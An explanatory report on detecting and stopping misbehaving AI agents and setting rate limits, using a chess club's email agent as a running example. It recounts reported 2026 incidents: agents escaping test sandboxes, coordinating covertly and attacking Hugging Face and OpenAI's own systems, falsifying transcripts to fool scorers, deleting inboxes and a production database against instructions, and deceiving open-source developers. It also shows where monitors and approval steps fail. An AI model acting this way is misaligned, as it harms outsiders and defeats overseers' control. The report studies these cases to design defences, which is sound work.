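A complete trace of an email agent includes copies of other people's emails. The hall owners didn't agree to having their emails copied, and the secretary may not want the club's committee to read everything she asked the agent to do. An employer could use such records to monitor its staff. Chan warns of excessive surveillance and the sale of personal data. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a report on an expert workshop, found that many mechanisms for seeing and controlling agents may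 conflict with privacy and security.

This justifies collecting less and protecting it better, but without any record the hall owners could not find out why an agent wrote to them. Chan proposes concentrating on high-stakes areas such as finance and law, or recording that an agent used a tool without keeping the inputs and outputs. The second idea suits an agent that only reads public web pages, but it removes too much when an agent sends emails. The secretary would know that the agent had sent 400 messages but not who had received them, and so could not apologise to those people.

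By default, Microsoft's software similarly logs the decision, the reason code and the rule that applied, but omits prompts, tool inputs and the model's output. Operators can use these logs to count refusals and notice a sudden rise. To investigate a particular refusal, they need a second, more detailed record that fewer people can access.

OWASP suggests shortening sensitive text, redacting it, or replacing it with a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the text. Shortening is risky because the harmful sentence may come at the end. An ordinary hash gives an email address little protection, since anyone with a list of likely addresses can compute their hashes and look for matches. A keyed hash is better because nobody can compute it without a secret key. The harness can still count distinct recipients, since each address always produces the same code. If something goes wrong, whoever holds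 the key can work out which people in the address book received a message.

Passwords and payment details should never enter the trace. The harness can replace them with labels before it writes the trace, so someone who steals the trace doesn't also get the club's bank login.

Deleting logs early protects people's privacy but destroys evidence of harm discovered later. The operator can reduce this conflict by keeping different parts of the log for different periods. The chess club might delete the text of its emails after 30 days and keep the recipients, decisions and totals for six months. If a hall owner complains within those 30 days, the secretary can keep the text from that run for longer. She also has to make sure that deletion covers any copies she has sent to a monitoring service.

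## Do people and monitors notice in time to stop an agent?

Even with a complete trace, an agent stops only after the harness records the harmful action, a person or monitoring program reads the record and recognises the harm, and a stop takes effect. In the formula for the worst case under a rate limit, the detection delay D is the time needed to record the action, read the record and recognise the harm, and the stop delay S is the time the stop needs to take effect.

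Each step can fail while the others work. Suppose the chess club's agent starts emailing everyone in the address book at two in the morning. The harness may record every email within a second, but the secretary doesn't open the trace until eight. She may then mistake the emails for ordinary enquiries, because each one mentions a dinner in March. Or she may see the problem immediately but press a stop button that only closes the progress window on her phone and leaves the agent running.

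The known dates of several incidents in 2026 give an idea of the delays:

| Incident | Event | Detection | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenClaw agent deletes a Meta researcher's email | February | At once | February |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents leave messages for each other during training | From 12 May | Late May | 5 August |
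| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government |
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal software service | From 26 June | 27 June (first alert), 5 July (takeover confirmed) | By 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI's agents attack OpenAI's own research systems | 13–19 July | 19 July | By 26 August |
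| Meta's models break into outside systems during tests | | | By 26 August |

OpenAI took more than six weeks to learn what its agent had done in the portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and the government found out twelve weeks after the event. Anthropic's breaches happened in misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta's admission appears in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

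Most of these dates come from the companies whose agents misbehaved. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases of misconduct by leading companies' agents, such as escaping from a test, inventing results or defying the user's wishes. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

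### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI describes how some of them got onto the internet anyway and, while looking for ways to cheat, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

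Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' written record. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The board received an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. A person who spent five seconds on each would have needed 97 hours to read them all.

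OpenAI stored these messages on its own systems, so it largely succeeded in recording them, but it failed to read them and recognise the problem, although staff had seen warning signs weeks before. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using an internal software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

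The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic brought the service down on 4 July. Responders discovered only then that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and repaired the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders handling the incident didn't realise how significant the message board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early on 8 July.

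The decision on 27 June is easier to understand in a hacking test, where staff expect suspicious behaviour. But a test can let an agent attack its assigned target and still have a rule that any activity elsewhere ends the run. A rate limit might have kept the service running, but the outage was what alerted responders. Operators therefore need an alert when a limiter refuses an unusual number of requests.

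OpenAI already had software that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It covered many training runs and most of OpenAI's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable, since one agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". But Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims, and a page would have helped only if the staff who received it had made a different decision from the one on 27 June.

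The attack on Hugging Face slowed down before OpenAI knew about it. According to Wijk and colleagues, many runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. Activity fell because these runs had ended and because the agents had failed to find anything useful for cheating. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work, which is a good reason to cap the length of runs.

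A cap on each run had less effect here than it would on isolated agents, because the board kept what earlier agents had learned. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and recruited them to try experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks.

In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some entries, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the falsification the researchers saw was small in scale, and the agents' reasoning indicated that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors finally read, but an operator can't assume that every trace is unaffected.

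### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own AI software, which sorts security signals and looks for connections between them. The intruders had moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

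Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to an open model on its own servers. It advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible but didn't know whose it was. It could secure its own systems, but it couldn't ask the operator to stop the agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials it had found in a separate investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this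 was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

By then, agents had spent six more days attacking OpenAI's own systems. The alert that led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. While staff investigated, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert, and deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning.

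OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the alert of 19 July would have required a pause by about 13:00, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

This is a large improvement, but an agent without a rate limit could still send 7,200 emails in an hour at two a second. A rate limit with a burst of five and a refill of twenty an hour would hold it to 25.

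### How closely people watch

Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, suggest that asking a person to approve every action does little to shorten the detection delay. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. This may partly be because users pay less attention to permission requests, but it may also be because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

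In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command.

The testers had none of their own files at stake, so the owner of a valuable database might do better. Anthropic also used the results to justify moving from human approval to an automatic check. But even though the stakes stayed the same throughout the session, the testers went from rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue is the more obvious explanation, though some of the decline could come from hasty testers getting through more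 requests and so making more of the later decisions.

Many users also turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. A harness can avoid some of this fatigue by asking less often. If it asks the secretary only when the agent would exceed its cap of five recipients, she reviews one unusual request instead of fifty ordinary ones.

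People can also watch an agent without approving each step. Anthropic studied this in February, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone more but also interrupted it more. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions and the most experienced users do so in over 40%, while the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking every action to stepping in when something looks wrong.

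Trust is only part of the explanation for the change. Anthropic notes, in text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so experienced users may have had more time to change the setting. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions went ahead before the interruptions. A programmer at a screen can interrupt an agent much more easily than someone who starts one and leaves it running overnight.

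Watching several agents lengthens the delay, even for a person who never gets tired. Suppose the secretary checks each agent in turn for six minutes, and each agent may send a burst of five emails and then twenty an hour. With one agent, she misses at most six minutes of activity, in which it can send 7 emails. With ten, an agent that goes wrong just after she checks it can run for an hour and send 25 emails before she returns. With twenty, it can run for two hours and send 45. She can shorten the delay by first checking agents that have hit a limit or used an unusual amount of their allowance.

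### How well software recognises a harmful action

Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used an automatic check by default. A separate model, the classifier, judges commands and other risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. A misguided agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and a web page can't give the classifier instructions. As a result, the classifier also sometimes lacks context, such as where the agent found the name of a file it is trying to delete.

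In the experiment with testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved and missed 6 that a person had rejected. An earlier version missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

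Claude Code also has an interaction cap on blocked actions. After three in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops relying on the classifier and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run. The rule is sensible because it works even when no single attempt looks serious enough to raise an alarm.

A classifier of this kind classifies one action at a time, but some harms become clear only from a whole trace, which is harder to assess. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes traces with dozens or hundreds of steps, in which one early decision causes the failure. Tracing the error by hand takes a lot of work and gives inconsistent results, while models used as judges can be unreliable on long runs.

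Researchers usually use step-level accuracy to measure how well a method finds the decisive step in a failed run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the proportion of failed runs in which the method names the same step as the human label. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 126 failed runs. The best method named the right step in 45.2% of them, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. This is useful to an engineer who has time to check several candidates, but it would be a poor basis for automatically undoing one action.

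An operator who stores only an agent's outputs makes later investigation harder. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which methods improved by up to 76.5% when they could read the agents' inputs and context as well as their outputs.

High scores can be misleading, though. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always marks the last step as the failure, without reading anything. It was right 67% to 96% of the time on their customer-service runs. In most of the failures, the agent had given up, so there was no single fatal error. They label such a run at the point where the agent gave up, which is the end of the run by construction.

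Naagarajan and Streif used replay to find the failures that had a fatal error. They applied the correct actions to a fresh copy of the database to find the desired result, then looked for the agent's first change that made that result unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a change. For those 66, guessing that the last step was the fatal one did little better than chance. These failures matter most to an operator who wants to stop an agent before it does something irreversible.

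Another test is whether a monitor can tell failed runs from successful ones. Researchers often score this as the chance that the monitor ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1. Zhao and colleagues averaged results from four points up to the end of a run. The best method scored 0.818 on programming tasks but only 0.645 on airline and retail customer service.

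Naagarajan and Streif also asked a language model to judge customer-service runs. It labeled 99% of them failures, and its stated confidence didn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. A monitor that read the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing text, scored 0.787. It scored 0.624 on failures with no tool error to reveal them. An operator who rents a commercial model normally can't read its activations.

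When harmful runs are rare, even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It raises 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A person who answers them all will soon be as tired as the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such monitors to decide which runs a person should review first.

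These benchmarks measure whether an agent failed at its task, not whether it harmed anyone. An agent can succeed in finding the chess club a hall but email 400 strangers in the process. Some harm to outsiders is also much easier to detect than a subtle mistake in reasoning, since a simple counter can show that an agent has written to more than five people.

### What a stop has to do

In February, an agent called OpenClaw that was working on Summer Yue's email started deleting her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that she tried several times to stop it remotely. "I couldn’t stop it from my phone," she wrote, as quoted by Fortune (2026), and she had to run to the Mac mini that the agent was using.

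Dataconomy reports that the agent deleted over 200 emails, and that connecting it to such a full inbox had triggered a technical process that removed Yue's instruction. Yue noticed and understood the problem at once, so the detection delay was close to zero, and almost all the damage came from the delay in stopping the agent. A harness that allowed ten deletions before asking her would have limited the damage to ten emails, wherever she was and whatever had happened to her instruction.

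A stop request typed into an agent's chat is just more text for the model. A working stop has to act on the software and accounts around the model instead:

1. **Block new actions.** The harness or gateway refuses every further tool call. This comes first because it is fast and doesn't require the model to cooperate.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The operator cancels the agent's logins and any accounts it has created. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.
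3. **Cancel queues and scheduled jobs.** This includes any emails that a rate limiter is holding back.
4. **Halt sub-agents and background programs.** OpenAI shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, and disabled 311 storage areas where agents had exchanged messages.
5. **Prevent new runs.** OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting at all. It reported on 23 July that every workload using the main model family was shut down, but found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

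The operator should save the trace and other evidence before deleting anything the agent made. She may also need to warn other companies, because revoking credentials on her own system doesn't disable those the agent took from someone else. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help for this.

Somebody also has to settle any half-finished tasks. The harness can make this easier by keeping a list of open commitments, such as two halls holding the same date for the chess club. Each entry would include the person to contact and the action needed to settle it. If the agent is merely slow or confused, the secretary could let it finish the current step and then pause. If it may be following an attacker's instructions, she should block it immediately and settle the open commitments herself.

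Someone also has to be able to trigger the stop from wherever they are likely to be. The secretary can test this by having the agent send harmless messages to her own address, then pressing stop on her phone. The number of messages that arrive afterwards gives her a realistic value for S. A daytime test doesn't measure how long she takes to answer an alert at night, so the harness needs a rule for when she doesn't respond. OpenAI is developing software that would end a test if the staff it pages fail to answer within a short time. The secretary's harness could likewise pause the agent after ten minutes without a reply, though false alerts would waste some nights.

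Restarting an agent needs as much care as stopping it. OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering the takeover of its software service. Agents reached the internet again within about a day because the repairs had covered only the weaknesses staff knew about. Under its new procedures, OpenAI will specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

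## Which harms do these controls miss?

Under a rate limit, an agent can do at most the harm of its worst possible action multiplied by the number of actions it can take before someone stops it. Several incidents in 2026 show how an operator can badly misjudge either factor.

### One action can be enough

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the database and all the backups stored with it in nine seconds, with a single call to Railway, the company that hosted them.

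According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”*, the agent had found a credential mismatch and fixed it by deleting the storage volume that held the data. It used a login token it had come across, and PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed deletions. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

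Most of these details come from Crane's own post, and The Verge warns that some of them rest on the chatbot's account of itself. Crane blamed his suppliers, so he may have judged them harshly, but he had little reason to invent an outage that affected his own customers. The lasting damage is less certain. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary, records significant data loss, but The Verge says the data was eventually recovered.

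No rate limit would have prevented the deletion, because even the strictest one has to allow a first action. The formula still holds, but h, the harm from one action, is the loss of the whole database and its backups. A cap on changed records would probably have failed too. The agent called Railway with a token it had found, so a counter in PocketOS's own database tool would not have counted the call.

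The best remedy is to make h smaller before the agent starts. A company can keep its backups in a separate account and ensure that no token the agent can access has permission to delete a volume. A hosting company can also keep a deleted volume for a week before erasing it. The same call would then cause some hours of downtime instead of the loss of months of bookings. The delays in the formula would also matter again, because the customer would have a week to notice the mistake and reverse it.

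A sent email can't be reversed in this way. If the chess club's agent might send a stranger the club's bank password, denying it access to the password protects the secretary better than a limit does, because the agent can't send a password it can't read.

### Harm that looks like ordinary work

A run can also be dangerous even if its numbers stay low throughout. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered this in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which agents tried to break into a simulated network. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the tenth was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

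In the worst run, Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the exercise and tried to get malicious code into it. Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline. The agent submitted the code as a bug fix and used a second account to vouch for it. In *Not an Isolated Case*, Pignati (2026) counts five deceptive emails to two developers. The chess club's cap of five recipients would have allowed all five emails, and a limit of two messages per person would have stopped only one or two.

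Counting actions would have worked better in another run. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that Mythos 5 created 145 code repositories and 33 software releases on GitHub. A cap of ten new repositories would have interrupted this activity early but would not have stopped the attack on the open-source project.

AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity on 28 July because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The type of traffic triggered the alert, and AISI ended every run within an hour. Dehghantanha proposes time-to-contain as a measure of an agent system's security, and AISI contained the activity quickly after the alert. But the activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The warning about the malicious code came from outside AISI, and SC Media identifies the person who alerted the project's maintainer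 as Sinan Can Demir.

These runs are poor evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do such things. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The task was hacking, and the instructions didn't rule out deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt forbade the intended way into the network, so the agent had no permitted way to succeed. Other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely they are elsewhere. The runs do show that an agent can attempt serious harm in a few ordinary-looking steps, without anyone telling it to.

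In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts. Six of the models tried at least once to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other four in 8% or less.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Astra's figure is also uncertain, because Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. The study covers only hacking challenges, so it provides no evidence about agents that book halls or answer customers.

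Anthropic also scanned about 141,000 of its own transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. This suggests that a rare event can stay hidden for months. If an agent limited to twenty emails an hour went undetected for seven months, it could send about 100,000 emails.

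An operator can respond by restricting where an agent may act, as well as how often. AISI is adding finer network controls to its hacking exercises, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run. Pignati points out that this monitoring is difficult in a hacking test, where permitted and forbidden actions both look like attacks. It is easier for most everyday tasks. An agent looking for a hall has no reason to open a GitHub account, so the harness can refuse the first attempt without needing to count attempts.

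### The $1.6 million weekend

Some losses build up while an agent stays within its rate limit. Writers often illustrate this with a weekend on which an agent supposedly ran up a $1.6 million bill. Nate's *API Cost Protection* presents it as a real incident from early 2026 and cites SD Times. The apidays newsletter *Community Spotlight* calls the same story an "example" shared by Derric Gilling, whom Nate also credits with the analysis.

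The original, SD Times' *The $1.6 Million Weekend*, describes a company that uses a language model in its software to review contracts at $1.58 each. On Friday evening, an agent retries a request that timed out. By Monday morning, the software has processed that contract a thousand times, and the article multiplies this by the thousand contracts in a batch. The article doesn't name the company or give a date, a bill or a witness. Until someone supplies one of these, the story is best treated as an invented illustration.

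Nate's retelling also gets the arithmetic wrong. In it, an agent retries a $1.58 call over a thousand times, which would cost about $1,600. A $1.6 million bill would take a million calls.

A million calls in the sixty hours from Friday evening to Monday morning is about 280 a minute. SD Times says they all respected the rate limit, which is possible on a service built for heavy use. A tighter limit of 100 a minute would still have allowed 360,000 calls, at a cost of nearly $570,000. The harm bound holds in this scenario, but it is too large to be useful because the number of permitted calls keeps growing until someone notices.

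Nate's other example is better documented. He cites a report in The Register that someone used a stolen key for Google's Gemini models to run up a bill of $82,314.44 in 48 hours. The key belonged to a Mexican start-up that normally spent $180 a month. The case shows how quickly charges from valid requests can add up, although a thief made these requests rather than a runaway agent.

A cap on total spending can limit slow losses, but it can also stop legitimate work. SD Times suggests tracking the cost of each session and gives the example of an agent that has made 127 identical requests and spent $200, at $3.21 a minute. A $200 cap would stop this agent after about an hour. The same cap would also halt a legitimate batch of a thousand contracts, which costs $1,580, about an eighth of the way through.

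For this job, the harness could count attempts per contract instead. If it allows at most two attempts per contract, the batch can't cost more than $3,160, however long the agent runs. The harness has to recognise a contract by its number or contents, because the agent may word each request differently. The limit also has to be what Nate calls a hard cap, which blocks further calls, rather than a soft cap, which lets them continue and charges for the excess.

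### Many agents, each within its limit

An agent with a token bucket can take at most b + rT actions in a period T, where b is the burst size and r is the refill rate. If n agents each have their own bucket, together they can take up to n(b + rT) actions. If they share one bucket, the limit stays at b + rT.

An operator can also give each agent its own bucket and an equal share of the refill. The burst is harder to divide, because a bucket that can't hold a full permit never allows an action. If each bucket can hold one permit, the n agents can together take at most n + rT actions. The true maximum is often lower, because fractions of a permit left in separate buckets can't be combined into an action.

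The table compares the three arrangements over 2 hours and 15 minutes. The full allowance permits a burst of five emails and refills at twenty an hour.

| Number of agents | Full allowance for each | Refill divided, burst of one each | One shared bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 700 | 35,000 | 700 | 50 |

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July, so the last row is plausible. Dividing the refill among agents keeps the total fairly low but leaves much of the allowance unused. With a hundred agents, each can send only one email every five hours once it has used its first permit, even if the other 99 have nothing to send.

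A shared bucket avoids that waste, but every agent has to check the same counter before it acts. Nate describes two ways of doing this in the gateway that his employer sells. In strict mode, the gateway checks the count before it processes a request, which adds a small delay. In asynchronous mode, it checks while the request goes ahead, so a few extra requests may get through when many arrive at once. The delay hardly matters for an agent sending email. If the counter breaks, though, the gateway either stops limiting all the agents or blocks them all.

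Sharing also lets one hijacked agent use up everyone's allowance, unless each agent has a smaller limit of its own underneath the shared one.

The operator may not know which agents belong together. AISI ran its agents separately, but one of them publicly exposed an access token for its GitHub account, and agents in other runs found the token and used the account. Pignati reports that one agent left the others a note asking them not to use up the account's shared quota. GitHub's quota covered all of them because it applied to the account, whereas a counter in each run's harness would have given every agent its own allowance.

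Agents run by different operators can't share a single rate limit. If forty clubs each use an agent to send one enquiry to the same hall, every agent stays within its limit, but the owner has forty emails to answer. Only the hall's booking site or email provider can count the enquiries together.

### Damage from the limit itself

A limiter can cause harm by refusing an action that the agent needs to complete or undo an earlier one. The harm bound omits this harm because it counts refused actions as harmless. Suppose three halls are holding a date for the chess club's dinner. The agent books one of them, but reaches its cap on emails before it can release the other two. Their owners may turn away other customers to keep the date free for a dinner that will be held elsewhere.

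The harness can check at the start of such a sequence whether enough allowance remains to finish it. It can also reserve a few permits for cancellations and corrections. An attacker who controls the agent could misuse that reserve, so it should be small and work only for messages to people the agent has already written to.

Limits can also cause extra activity. In SD Times' scenario, an agent reaches its time limit for a response and resends the request, although the service may still be working on the first one. Retries multiply when several layers of software make them independently. If the model tries a failed call three times, the harness tries each of those calls three times, and the email software does the same for each of the harness's attempts, one intended email can become 27 requests.

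A better design lets only one layer retry and gives each intended action a number that stays the same on every attempt. The receiving service can then recognise a repeat and return the first result instead of acting twice. This works only with services that check the number, so an operator should find out which ones do before allowing automatic retries of payments or emails.

Even a limit that causes no accidents can prevent useful work. AISI reports that raising the usual caps on computing power in its tests changed how difficult a task agents could solve, so a cap set too low will stop some agents that would have finished their tasks.

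An agent with no permitted way to finish a task may also look for a forbidden one. AISI thinks its misconfigured prompts had this effect, since nearly impossible tasks seem to push models towards breaking rules. This doesn't explain the runs with correct instructions, however. When an agent reaches a cap, the harness should give it a legitimate next step, such as reporting what remains undone and asking the operator to raise the cap.

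### Agents that work around limits

A capable agent may treat a limit as an obstacle to its task, and the record may not show what it intended. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this by recreating the worst of AISI's runs in a simulation and editing the agent's notes to include up to sixteen pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task with all sixteen edits, it continued the attack in every sample. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

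The agents' written reasoning often gave no warning. When models attacked in these simulations, they considered possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but acknowledge that their evidence comes largely from the models' own words, which they can't verify.

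They also cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. An operator should therefore have the harness judge each action against the user's instructions, as Claude Code's classifier does, without considering the agent's justification.

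## How should limits be chosen for a particular agent?

An operator can find a suitable rate limit by deciding how much harm she could accept and working backwards. If she can accept at most N harmful actions, the harm bound for a token bucket gives the highest refill rate r, where b is the burst, c the number of actions in flight, and D + S the time it takes to detect the problem and stop the agent:

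r ≤ (N − b − c) / (D + S).

### Working back from an acceptable loss

Suppose the chess club's secretary decides she could accept at most 30 unwanted messages. The burst is five messages, no messages are in flight, and detecting and stopping a problem take 2.5 hours in total. The rate limit can then be at most (30 − 5) / 2.5 = 10 messages an hour.

The table shows the highest hourly rate for other choices, with the same burst:

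| Most unwanted messages she accepts | Delay of 2.5 hours | Delay of 1.25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 |

If the secretary lowers her tolerance from 30 messages to 20, the rate has to fall from 10 an hour to 6. But if she also halves the delay, the agent can send 12 an hour, which is more than the original 10. An alert on her phone that shortens the delay may therefore improve both safety and speed more than further debate about the right rate.

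A business with a steady workload can solve for the delay instead. If a shop's agent has to send 25 messages an hour to keep up with customers, then with the same burst and tolerance the shop has (30 − 5) / 25 = 1 hour to notice a problem and stop the agent. If nobody can respond that quickly, the shop should either make each message less harmful, for example by restricting the agent to fixed templates, or leave the job to its staff.

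If nobody would stop the agent for eight hours overnight, the secretary's limit falls to three messages an hour. She could instead have the harness send messages only between nine and six. But the bucket refills overnight, so an agent that goes wrong late in the afternoon gets a second burst the next morning. Allowing for both bursts, she can set the rate to at most (30 − 10) / 2.5 = 8 messages an hour.

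The formula doesn't determine what N should be. Thirty unwanted messages that take two minutes each would waste an hour of hall owners' time, and the hall owners had no say in the figure. Other operators are making the same choice. If a thousand clubs are each willing to risk 30 unwanted messages, and a malicious page on a popular booking site hijacks all their agents, strangers could receive 30,000. The secretary should therefore choose a lower number than she would if hers were the only agent.

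For a task of known size, such as writing to five halls, a cap protects better than any of these rates. Rates matter most for agents that run continuously, because their work has no natural total.

### An agent that reads, writes and buys

Now suppose the agent may also reply to hall owners and pay a deposit. Each kind of action needs its own limits, because an extra page load costs a website almost nothing, while an extra payment costs the club money. This is one reasonable design:

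| Action | Rate | Cap for the run | Approval | If the harness can't read its counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load a page | Burst of 10, then 6 a minute | 100 pages, 20 from any one site | None | Allow sites already visited, refuse new ones |
| Write to a new person | Burst of 1, then 6 an hour | 5 people, one message each | The first message, whose text the others must follow | Refuse |
| Reply to someone who has answered | Burst of 2, then 10 an hour | 10 replies, 3 to any one person | Every reply | Refuse |
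| Make a payment | One in progress at a time | 2 payments, $200 in total | Every payment | Refuse |

A typical search for a hall takes thirty or forty rounds of the agent loop, so a limit of 100 pages leaves plenty of room. The limit of 20 per site protects small websites from an agent that gets stuck on one of them.

The first enquiries take at least 40 minutes to go out. If the secretary can stop the agent within 15 minutes, at most two enquiries reach anyone after something goes wrong. She reads the first enquiry, and the harness sends the others only if they use the same text with the hall's name changed. This check also prevents the agent from putting a password in the fourth message.

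She has to read the replies because one of them could commit the club to a booking. The harness reserves two of the ten for cancellations so that the agent can release halls it has provisionally booked. The approval column adds up to at most 13 requests per run. She can read that many properly, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment had become much less careful after 50.

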